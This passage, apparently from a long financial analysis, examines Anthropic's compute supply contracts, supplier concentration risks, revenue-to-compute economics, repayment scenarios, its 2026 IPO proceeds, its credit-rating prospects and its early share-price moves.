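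Anthropic could lose SpaceX's capacity before it has enough to replace it. Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, while Anthropic expects to pay almost all of its $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. SpaceX may be providing a little over a gigawatt at full delivery. Volta's Norwegian site and the Louisiana campus should together add about 370 megawatts by the middle of 2027, about a third of SpaceX's capacity. The first TPUs from Broadcom's larger lease might cover some of the rest if they arrive early in the year.

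### The case for many suppliers

The best reason to use many suppliers is that they can build at the same time. The forecast has Anthropic adding 4.5 gigawatts in 2027, almost as much as all of Azure used in 2023, and probably no single company could add that much for one customer in a year.

Smaller suppliers also have power connections that the big clouds missed or passed over. Parekh lists several current and former Bitcoin miners among Anthropic's partners, including Riot Platforms, which signed a $9 billion computing deal in August, and IREN, whose deal neither company has announced. Anthropic is also discussing up to a gigawatt with Stream Data Centers, which bought two sites from a failed hydrogen project. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) puts the rent for TeraWulf's Kentucky campus at $19 billion over 20 years, above an earlier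 estimate of $16 billion based on typical prices. The first phase should open in the second half of 2027, according to the same article.

Using many suppliers also protects Anthropic if one fails. Suppose Anthropic could buy all the capacity it needs from one supplier with a 10% chance of being late, or from ten that each have a 20% chance, independent of the others. With ten suppliers, twice as much capacity would be late on average, and there is an 89% chance that at least one supplier would be late. But the chance that half or more would be late is only about 3%, compared with a 10% chance that the single supplier leaves Anthropic with no new capacity. A company that can ration its service for a few months might reasonably accept more late capacity on average in exchange for a smaller chance of a severe shortage.

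This calculation only works if the suppliers' delays are unrelated. If all ten are waiting for the same chip, they will be late together.

The argument about bargaining power is weaker. Anthropic can compare prices, and its rate at Volta seems to be about 15% lower than at Nscale for the same generation of chips. It could also send new business to Amazon if Google raised its prices. But it can't back out of the minimums it has already promised, and suppliers usually have the stronger position in a shortage. Anthropic paid SpaceX roughly twice Nscale's price per megawatt because it needed the machines immediately. Having more suppliers should strengthen its position more when compute is plentiful.

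### Running Claude on four kinds of chip

AMD's GPUs are the latest addition to Anthropic's chips. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a deal for up to two gigawatts of them, with AMD investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic. To use that capacity, Anthropic has to make Claude run well on another family of chips.

According to Forlini, the software that assigns Anthropic's jobs to different chips also helps keep costs down. Anthropic calls it a "proprietary orchestration layer" and hasn't published the details, but any such system has to solve some of the same problems.

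Engineers first prepare a version of each model for each chip family and check that all the versions give equally good answers. Routing software tracks which machines have which model loaded, how busy they are and what they cost to use. When a customer sends a request, the software picks a group of machines with the right model and enough free memory, and it may give priority to a group that is nearby or that Anthropic has to pay for anyway. If a site fails, it sends new requests elsewhere. The software can do much less for a large training run, which normally stays on one type of chip in one place.

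Every extra chip family gives engineers another version to test and more chances to make mistakes. Anthropic later explained that in August 2025 a faulty setting on TPU servers caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Separately, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. The problems showed up differently on different hardware, which made them harder to diagnose.

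The work is probably worth it at Anthropic's size. Several hundred engineers at $1 million each a year would cost less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute spending. A company with a tenth of the compute might do better to stay with one kind of chip.

### Suppliers with the same weak points

Forkast describes Anthropic's suppliers as a portfolio in which no single failure can stop Claude from answering customers. That is probably true of a fire, a local power cut or one company's bankruptcy, but less true of problems further back in the supply chain, where apparently separate contracts depend on the same few companies.

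| Shared dependency | Where Anthropic relies on it | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Nscale, Volta, SpaceX, Microsoft and CoreWeave | GPUs arrive late at several suppliers at once |
| Broadcom | TPUs in Google's cloud and in Anthropic's leased data centers | fewer TPUs, and no guarantor for the next loans |
| Google | TPU design, cloud service, and rent guarantees in New York and Louisiana | less capacity and less support for borrowing |
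| Blackstone | both finance companies that buy Anthropic's leased TPUs | the next batch of chips is harder to finance |
| TSMC and the memory makers | all four chip families | every supplier has a shortage |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the main processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. An earthquake or a blockade that closed its factories would stop new deliveries of all four companies' processors, although machines already in data centers would keep working.

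After TSMC, Anthropic relies most on Google and Broadcom. The announced maximums for TPUs total about 9.5 gigawatts, roughly half the capacity that suppliers have announced for Anthropic, though some of those figures probably overlap. Google also guarantees the rent at some sites, including the one in Louisiana, according to The Decoder.

Some lenders also appear in more than one deal. Blackstone helped finance both batches of leased TPUs. Apollo, its partner in the first, also backs Stream, which may become one of Anthropic's landlords. These firms could lend more because they know Anthropic well, but they also limit how much they will risk on one customer. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, they would probably all become more cautious at once.

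### Research, customers and shortages

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Downing reports less than a third went to serving Claude's customers. Parekh says Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on inference (running a finished model).

Anthropic can partly ease a shortage by moving machines from research to serving customers. If a third of its machines serve customers, moving another twentieth of the total from research would increase serving capacity by about 15%. But less research now could mean a weaker Claude next year. Some machines are also hard to reassign, particularly in the middle of a training run.

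Anthropic has probably had to make this choice often, since it says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Subscribers notice this mainly through usage limits. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits on top of those that reset every few hours, after some people ran its coding tool around the clock.

Customers can also get slower answers or error messages at busy times. Outages are weaker evidence of a shortage, since many come from software faults that extra chips wouldn't prevent. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it has lost by turning customers away.

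### What a month is worth

Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish sites early. The Information explained why in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, using the Louisiana campus as an example. According to Parekh, if the site's 245 megawatts of usable compute started one month early, Anthropic could earn at least $1.3 billion in extra revenue. Leasing the chips from a cloud provider for that month might cost around $200 million, leaving a gross margin of about 85%.

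The $1.3 billion figure is based on investors' and analysts' estimates. It assumes that every chip serves paying customers and that there is enough demand at today's prices to fill the site immediately. If Anthropic used only a third of the site for customers, as it does with its computing capacity overall, the extra revenue would be about $430 million.

The $200 million covers only the chips. Hut 8's rent is about $39 million a month, and electricity might add $12 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. With those included, the margin would be about 81% if the whole site served customers, and 42% if only a third of it did.

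If a lease runs for a fixed number of years from delivery, getting the chips a month early also ends the lease a month early, so Anthropic has them for the same length of time. It benefits from having them while they are new and compute is scarce, but it will have to replace them a month sooner. The $1.3 billion is therefore better understood as the sales Anthropic could make during that month than as a permanent addition to its income.

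Other estimates of this kind are even less certain. Parekh cites an energy analyst's calculation that leading AI companies could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour for electricity and still earn a return. But the Louisiana figures imply revenue of only about $7,300 per megawatt-hour of usable compute, so a company paying $12,791 there would lose money. Ordinary electricity costs around $50 per megawatt-hour, so both estimates still imply that Anthropic can afford to pay much more for power if it gets a site running sooner.

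At the Louisiana rate, Nscale's 460 megawatts could bring Anthropic about $2.4 billion a month in sales, or $800 million if a third of the machines served customers. Anthropic's rent would be about $620 million a month. A three-month delay at Monarch could cost Anthropic between $2.4 billion and $7.3 billion in sales, while saving it about $1.9 billion in rent. The reports of the contract mention no compensation for lost sales, only Anthropic's right to leave if Nscale misses its deadlines.

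## Whether revenue can cover the commitments

At its July to September 2026 sales pace, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion a year. Its compute contracts commit it to paying $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. Its revenue therefore has to keep growing to cover compute alone, without counting staff pay.

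Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the amended filing of 2 November. Early press reports had put it at $16.8 billion.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | just under 0.7 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 1.4 |
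| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

Some of these amounts are estimates. The revenue for late 2025 is Sacra's twelve-month figure minus revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The first-quarter compute bill is the half-year total of $8.945 billion, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), minus the second-quarter bill.

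A newer but weaker figure is Anthropic's "run-rate revenue", which it put at about $81 billion on 31 October. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription fees. If a few customers ran one-off jobs worth $500 million in total during those 28 days, the run rate would rise by $6.5 billion. Anthropic warns that the number isn't a forecast, and no outsider has checked it.

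### Why revenue outgrew compute

The revenue-to-compute ratio, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", tripled in six months. Tully gives two figures for the last quarter of 2025, 67 cents and 0.69, and a figure of 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026.

Much of the improvement came from serving customers at a lower cost relative to revenue. According to Kahn, it cost Anthropic $2.4 billion to run Claude for its customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose about 1,300%. The cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents. Better chips and software could explain the drop, as could customers moving to more expensive models, but the reports don't separate the causes.

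The rest of the compute bill is mostly research, and research costs don't automatically rise with sales. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand companies or a million go on to use it. (Kahn puts research compute at $9.7 billion for the half-year, which can't be right because it is more than the whole compute bill. It may be the full research budget, salaries included.)

The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $3 of extra revenue between the first and second quarters, but only $1.26 between the second and third.

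The main reason for the dip was probably the $5.0 billion of short-term compute. If Anthropic paid about twice the long-term price for it, as the comparison between SpaceX and Nscale suggests, the same machines under long contracts would have cost about $2.5 billion and the ratio would have been about 2.3. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports TechCrunch's view that the dip was more likely temporary than lasting. TechCrunch also linked the dip to smaller suppliers such as Nscale, but Nscale can't have contributed, because it won't deliver any machines to Anthropic until late 2027.

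### What the ratio leaves out

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, despite the ratio of 1.72. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for compute. Staff cost $1.7 billion, mostly paid in shares, and a program that matches employees' donations added a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion. The remaining expenses were about $3.9 billion.

Some of that remainder is probably the cloud companies' cut of Claude sales. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces "gross", at the full price the customer pays. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20 (a made-up share). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a separate $20 expense, and the ratio includes only the $100. If a quarter of third-quarter revenue came through the clouds on those terms,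 the ratio would have been 1.63 after subtracting their share.

The ratio may also leave out interest on the leased chips, if those contracts count as finance leases. At an 8% interest rate, the $63 billion batch of TPUs alone could add about $5 billion of interest in its first full year.

Excluding stock pay and the donation charge, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion in the third quarter. This was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute took 58% of revenue, so other costs took about 27%. If that 27% holds, Anthropic breaks even on this adjusted basis when compute takes about 73% of revenue, meaning revenue is about 1.37 times compute costs.

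The much larger net loss, $23.3 billion for the quarter, was mostly a non-cash charge, although Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes it largely to computing costs. Ehsan's breakdown puts the charge at $21.9 billion, mainly on notes that convert into Anthropic shares. When the shares become more valuable, accountants record a bigger debt to the noteholders and book the increase as a loss. For the first nine months, Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion, $94 billion of it from this kind of adjustment.

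### Long contracts with suppliers, short ones with customers

Anthropic buys compute under contracts that run for five, ten or twenty years, but it sells Claude mostly by the token. In the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue, or 80%, came from businesses that paid by usage. Kahn reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

On 30 June, customers had firmly committed to buy $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet provided, including service they had already paid for. Anthropic's own purchase commitments, together with leases that had not yet begun, came to $587 billion, about 54 times as much.

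That comparison exaggerates the problem, because some of the leases run into the 2040s and hardly any business has customers signed up for that long. A one-year comparison is fairer. The $10.8 billion would cover at most 15% of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, and it equals about two months of sales at the third-quarter pace.

Many sound businesses make long commitments while their customers are free to leave. A supermarket may sign a 20-year lease even though its shoppers can switch stores at any time, and its landlord doesn't worry much because people will still buy food. Anthropic's customers have less settled habits, since most have used Claude heavily for a year or less.

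Those customers have been spending more so far. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much as they had then. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year has grown from about 950 to more than 11,900. But companies that raised their spending this fast without a contract requiring it could also cut it quickly.

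Sacra puts Anthropic's five largest customers at about 25% of revenue for the first nine months and 21% in the third quarter. If those five halved their use, Anthropic would lose about $7 billion in revenue a year, nearly as much as it will owe Nscale.

Anthropic is trying to match its revenue more closely to its minimum compute payments by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make its revenue more predictable, but the discounts mean it must sell more tokens to cover the same payments.

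### Three scenarios

The percentages below show the compute bill as a share of yearly revenue at different revenue levels, based on the payment schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The bill includes some other commitments, but nearly all of it is for compute and the buildings and power that compute needs.

| Yearly bill | Revenue stays at $67.8 billion | Revenue doubles to $136 billion | Revenue quadruples to $271 billion |
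| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027: $70.7 billion | 104% | 52% | 26% |
| The same year, keeping SpaceX's machines: about $86 billion | 126% | 63% | 32% |
| Average for October 2027 to December 2030: $117 billion | 173% | 86% | 43% |
| The same period, keeping SpaceX until 2029: about $143 billion | 211% | 106% | 53% |

The rows with SpaceX use the earlier estimate that the disclosed schedule counts only the payments Anthropic can no longer avoid.

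If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would lose money every year but could pay its bills until about October 2030. This assumes its other costs stayed at 27% of revenue, or $18 billion a year, which would leave it short by $21 billion in the first year and by $68 billion a year after that. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised $81.3 billion more in its IPO. In practice, it would run into trouble sooner, because lenders and suppliers would see the shortfall coming and the credit might not be available.

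If revenue doubled, Anthropic could easily pay the first year's bill. In the later period, compute would take 86% of revenue, above the 73% break-even point, so Anthropic would lose about $18 billion a year. It has enough cash to cover the loss, but shareholders would be paying for machines that customers didn't need.

If revenue quadrupled, Anthropic would make an adjusted profit of about $80 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, and the contracts would look cheap. But the 43% in the table is probably too low for this case. At the third quarter's ratio of compute to sales, Anthropic would need about $158 billion of compute a year. It would have to rent more, presumably in a hurry and at high prices, unless it found ways to get more out of each chip.

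On the adjusted basis, Anthropic needs yearly revenue of about $97 billion to break even in the first year and about $160 billion in the later period. The second figure is 2.4 times the third-quarter pace, and it would be close to $200 billion if Anthropic kept SpaceX until 2029.

### When token prices fall

Revenue in the scenarios above depends on how many tokens Anthropic sells and the price of each. If the price falls while the machines cost the same, the bill for them takes up a larger share of revenue. The next table uses the $117 billion bill for late 2027 to 2030. It assumes that prices fall for the 80% of revenue that customers pay by use, and that subscription prices stay the same.

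| Fall in usage prices | Sales volume stays the same | Volume doubles | Volume quadruples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 173% | 86% | 43% |
| 25% | 216% | 108% | 54% |
| 50% | 288% | 144% | 72% |

If prices halved, Anthropic would have to sell four times as much to roughly break even. Token prices across the AI industry have fallen by much more than half within a few years for work of the same quality, so the bottom row isn't an extreme case.

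Still, the table somewhat overstates the harm from a price cut. Lower prices usually increase use, and customers often switch to a newer, more expensive model when the old one gets cheaper. Anthropic can also afford to charge less per token, because serving customers costs only 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Halving prices would raise that to about 30 cents at most. The difficulty is that the research bill and the minimum payments don't shrink when tokens get cheaper.

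Price cuts have cost Anthropic fairly little so far. According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

### The optimists' case

To reach $97 billion in the year to September 2027, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 15% a quarter, a third of the latest quarter's rate. If Anthropic also kept the SpaceX machines, revenue would have to grow by about 23% a quarter. If Ehsan's figures are right, the revenue run rate rose by 14% in October alone.

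Mowshowitz thinks the third-quarter slowdown was temporary. Users disliked some of Anthropic's models from that period, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and businesses may use less AI over the summer. If those were the causes, one strong model could reverse the slowdown, and October's rise fits that explanation. But October is only one month, and businesses returning from summer holidays would produce the same rise.

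Williams found that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Tully calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had $3.45 billion left from its operations after paying for property and equipment, though it will pay for most of the construction later, as rent.

Margins could improve if Anthropic replaces expensive short-term capacity with long-term capacity, as it plans to. It would then pay less per machine in 2028 than it did in the summer of 2026, though it would have many more machines.

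Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic signs contracts with bad outcomes in mind. According to EconoTimes, he told a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

This would be a strong argument if the policy still holds, but Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed most of the contracts. Anthropic had about $105 billion of purchase commitments and future leases at the end of 2025, and has almost nine times as much now. To follow the same rule today, it would need to forecast revenue of around $160 billion a year for the late 2020s even in its pessimistic case, or plan to cover some of the gap with cash.

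### The sceptics' case

Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors note that this was the first quarter in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

Williams suggests that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be approaching saturation. Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and their number is limited. If Williams is right, Anthropic would need people in other professions to adopt Claude as eagerly. Either saturation or a summer of unpopular models could explain the third-quarter results. Fourth-quarter revenue should be better evidence, especially if Anthropic discloses how much came from new customers.

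Anthropic tells investors that its growth rate will decline over time and warns that its run rate could slow sharply. Before the filing was public, *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026) reported similar doubts about the company's spending.

Competition makes the fixed costs riskier. A customer that uses Claude through software can often switch to a rival model with modest changes, so Anthropic may have to match a competitor's price cut within weeks. Google can use advertising profits to keep prices low for a long time, but Anthropic has no other business to support it and must pay its suppliers the same minimums whatever it charges.

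The sceptics have a much stronger case about 2028 to 2030 than about the next twelve months. October's revenue run rate was already higher than the compute bill for the next twelve months, and Anthropic has several times the cash it would need to cover a shortfall. But in 2028 to 2030, it needs well over twice its current revenue from products that have existed for only a few years. Tripling revenue in four years would be remarkable for almost any company of this size, although Anthropic more than tripled its revenue between the first and third quarters of 2026.

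### What Anthropic could do if demand fell

Anthropic would save the most by canceling its SpaceX commitment. If it gave notice as early as it can, it would save about $15 billion by September 2027 and far more afterwards. It can cancel little else on its own initiative.

Radar Digital reports that only $4.3 billion of the payments due in the first twelve months is under conditional or terminable contracts. The rest of that year's payments, roughly $66 billion, is therefore close to fixed. Another $209.5 billion under conditional or terminable contracts is due later, and many of these contracts end only if a supplier fails to meet its conditions.

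If demand for AI dropped, more suppliers would probably fail in this way, because lenders would become reluctant to finance unfinished data centers. Some of Anthropic's obligations would disappear along with those projects. Nscale's building in West Virginia could be one of them if it still had no loans by then. Anthropic would still have to pay for the finished sites, whether it needed them or not.

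Anthropic could in principle sublet computing capacity, and SpaceX did something similar with Colossus 1. It's unclear from reports of the filing whether Anthropic may sublet, and a cloud company would have little reason to let a customer resell its machines in competition with it. The dedicated sites look more suitable. By the earlier estimates, the Kentucky building and the chips to fill it would cost about $357 million a month. If a tenant paid half that, Anthropic would still lose almost $180 million a month, half of what it would lose with the site idle. A tenant would be hard to find if other AI companies were also trying to get rid of space.

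Anthropic could delay some spending by leaving new buildings empty and not ordering chips for them. In Kentucky, this would avoid about four fifths of the monthly cost. It could also pay part of its TPU rent with the Broadcom notes, but it would then owe more later. Cutting research would not lower the bill for machines under take-or-pay contracts, because Anthropic must pay the same amount even when they are switched off.

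Anthropic's remaining option would be to renegotiate. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon might well prefer to spread the payments over more years, or take some of them in shares, than push Anthropic toward bankruptcy. Google has a similar interest. The landlords and the lenders behind the leased chips generally don't own Anthropic shares, so they would have less reason to be patient. For the TPUs, Broadcom's guarantee protects many of those lenders, so Broadcom would have the most to gain from a compromise.

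## What the commitments meant for the IPO

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had given investors (Anthropic, 2026). Investors had known about the $900.9 billion of commitments for eight days, and they still paid more and bought more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Anthropic received about $117 billion, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies. Together with the money it already had, this would pay for more than half of the commitments due by the end of 2030.

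### How much the sale raised

News reports gave several totals for the money raised because Anthropic enlarged the sale at the last minute. In its filing of 17 November, Anthropic still planned to sell 825 million shares, and Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (2026) multiplied that number by the final price to get $68.5 billion. The sale covered 980 million shares, which gives $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale also had an option on another 147 million shares and had used all of it by the time the sale closed on 20 November.

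| Reported total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $68.5 billion | the 825 million shares first planned, at the final price |
| $81.3 billion | the 980 million shares priced on 18 November |
| $93.5 billion | those shares plus the banks' 147 million |
| $107.3 billion | the 980 million shares plus the private sale |
| $119.5 billion | everything |

Of the $119.5 billion, Anthropic kept roughly $91 billion from the public sale and the full $26 billion from the private one. The rest went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6 million of the shares for about $2 billion, and to the banks. Cape Fear Advisors put the banks' fee at 56 cents a share, or about $620 million.

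The valuation of about $1.5 trillion is based on about 18.1 billion shares, including some that don't exist yet, such as those Anthropic may have to issue to its employees and to Amazon. Only about 13.4 billion shares were outstanding after the sale, worth $1.11 trillion at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) mentions an earlier expectation of a $2 trillion valuation.

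### The partners' $26 billion

As the press reported, Anthropic's compute partners bought another $26 billion of shares, though "partners" describes some of them only loosely. Anthropic isn't known to buy anything directly from Micron or TSMC, but its suppliers depend on companies like them for chips. Amazon, SpaceX and Nscale did not take part.

| Buyer | Amount | Main role in Anthropic's compute |
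| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10.0 billion | TPUs and cloud service |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | GPUs at several suppliers |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | GPUs |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | leased TPUs |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | memory |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | cloud service |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | chip manufacturing |

All seven paid $83 a share, the same as the public, and received non-voting Class N shares. Each had agreed to spend a fixed number of dollars, so the higher price got them fewer shares, about 2.4% of the company between them. They didn't have to promise to keep the shares for a set period, as insiders often do at an IPO. However, the shares are unregistered, and US rules normally make buyers of such shares wait about six months before selling them on the open market.

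The purchases came from companies that know the business well, but they are weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than they seem because much of the money was tied to earlier agreements. Google was using an option from its April funding agreement, and AMD was meeting half of a commitment of up to $5 billion that came with its chip deal. Cape Fear Advisors think Nvidia's $10 billion is probably the investment it agreed to in 2025. Microsoft's $1 billion could be part of the up to $5 billion it announced alongside Nvidia's investment. Only the other $2.5 billion, from Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, has no known link to an earlier promise.

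Google's purchase probably also uses up half of the $20 billion that Anthropic could have requested from it later. In return, Anthropic has $10 billion in cash now, which is a good trade because the cash has no revenue targets and never has to be repaid.

### How long the money lasts

Anthropic didn't set the money aside for any particular project in its announcements of the sale. Most of it will presumably be spent on compute eventually.

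| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September | $146.6 billion |
| Public share sale, after the banks' fee | about $91 billion |
| Private share sale | $26 billion |
| Total | about $264 billion |
| Commitments due October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |

The first row probably includes a $15 billion credit line that banks led by Morgan Stanley completed in September (董, 2026, *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*). Subtracting it would leave about $249 billion of Anthropic's own money.

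The total is almost four times the first year's bill. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs, it could keep paying its suppliers until about May 2029. The earlier estimate, that it would run out of money around October 2030, was based on revenue staying at the third-quarter level and included other costs, but counted only $81.3 billion from the IPO. With the full proceeds, Anthropic would have roughly $22 billion left at the end of 2030.

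Anthropic is unlikely to rely on the IPO proceeds alone for four years. If sales grow, it will want more compute than it has signed for, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. According to 董, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might seek new funding sooner than it expects. The proceeds are better seen as a reserve that lets Anthropic survive a bad year or two and helps persuade others to lend.

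### What a listing changes for lenders

Before the IPO, lenders had to judge Anthropic on very little information. In June a small credit-rating agency, KBRA, rated it BB+, one step below "investment grade", the range that agencies consider fairly safe. According to a Financial Times account relayed by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, KBRA had revenue, adjusted operating income and a company forecast for the second quarter, but not free cash flow. It estimated the missing figures itself and used a simple risk score instead of a full financial model.

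As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its accounts every quarter, so lenders, including its suppliers' banks, can now check its cash, debts and lease payments without its permission. Anthropic can also sell more shares fairly quickly if it runs short of cash, although it might have to sell them at a low price.

A credit rating matters because many insurers and pension funds can't hold much debt rated below investment grade. The $35 billion of loans for Anthropic's first batch of leased TPUs gives an idea of how Anthropic's credit affects borrowing costs. Lenders accepted about 5.75% on the senior debt, which Broadcom guaranteed, but wanted about 8.5% on the junior debt, where they depended on Anthropic for repayment. The gap overstates the effect of Anthropic's own credit, because junior lenders also want a higher rate for being repaid last.

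A stronger Anthropic could lower the interest rate on Nscale's loans for Monarch. The earlier estimate assumed that Nscale borrows $30 billion over six years. At 8.5% interest, Anthropic's rent would fall about $700 million a year short of covering Nscale's running costs and loan payments. At 5.75%, the gap would be around $150 million a year. Nscale won't get the same rate as on a loan guaranteed by Broadcom, but even a smaller reduction would narrow the gap.

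Anthropic's bankers understood this well before the sale. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that the bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings as quickly as possible. So far, most predictions have been for a rating below investment grade. Blackstone, which has helped finance both batches of leased TPUs, told investors to expect this, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times story. It had earlier expected an investment-grade rating. After the IPO, managers of large bond funds were still predicting a rating in the BB range, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three agencies that matter most, had not published ratings by 23 November.

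When SpaceX listed in June, it told investors it was committed to an investment-grade rating, got one from all three big agencies and sold $25 billion of bonds the same month. Anthropic's filing contains almost nothing about credit ratings, according to 董. Tony Trzcinka, who manages bonds at Impax Asset Management, thinks Anthropic's current level of debt would justify an investment-grade rating. But he expects the agencies to look closely at the size of its commitments, its short history and its deals with its own investors.

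The main benefit of a good credit rating would be access to the market for investment-grade corporate bonds, which Radar Digital puts at $8.6 trillion. Anthropic could borrow there in its own name instead of relying on Broadcom and Google to reassure lenders. A smaller benefit would be lower interest on its $15 billion credit line. The rate would be half a percentage point lower with an A rating than with the lowest investment-grade rating, saving $75 million a year if Anthropic borrowed the full amount.

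The IPO has clearly made Anthropic a more creditworthy tenant for Nscale. A lender to Monarch in August would have been relying on a private company with no published accounts. The same lender can now see that Anthropic holds cash worth more than five times the total value of the Nscale contract. But none of that cash is reserved for Nscale. Any benefit has also been slow to arrive, since Nscale still had no announced loans two weeks after Anthropic's debut.

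### Warnings in the filing and what analysts made of them

Anthropic warned investors about late deliveries and unused capacity. It also told them that its ability to meet the commitments depends on winning more customers and revenue, EconoTimes reports.

The commitments looked a little firmer in the final prospectus. About $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion was in contracts that depend on conditions or that a party can end, down from $213.8 billion in the 2 November version. The remaining $714.7 billion was about $33 billion more than before. Radar Digital doesn't explain the change. A supplier may have met its conditions, or Anthropic may have passed its deadline for leaving a contract.

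Bond investors were more worried than share buyers. Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management asked the Wall Street Journal how anyone could price a company committed to spending $900 billion "over the next two years". His question is a good one, but the commitments run for longer than that. Anthropic owes roughly $190 billion in the two years to September 2028, and about half of the total falls due after 2030.

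Bondholders and shareholders can agree on the facts about Anthropic's compute commitments and still disagree about price. Bondholders get back at most their original sum plus interest, so they care mainly about how likely Anthropic is to run out of money. Shareholders' gains have no upper limit, because they keep the profit if the machines bring in far more than they cost. A risky bet with a large possible payoff can therefore justify both a poor credit rating and a high share price.

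Some share analysts were also doubtful. In October, the research firm New Constructs argued that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments by then, so that valuation would make the business and all its contracts worth almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with $17 billion of quarterly revenue, unless one expects growth to stop just as the largest bills come due.

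Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) also quotes a more favorable analyst, Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research, who called the listing "a critical step in reassuring the market" but only a beginning.

### The share price since the listing

Anthropic's shares swung widely in their first two weeks.

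| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | just above $97 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | about $89 | +7% |
| about 24 November | roughly $82 | −1% |
| 1 December | above $110 | at least +33% |
| early December | $119.68 | +44% |

The last price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which also gives a record high of $123.18.

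The first day's rise doesn't show that investors approved of the compute contracts. The share price on 19 November also reflected buyers' expectations about Claude's next models, competition with Google and OpenAI, and interest rates. The commitments weren't news that day, because Anthropic had published the total on 10 November.

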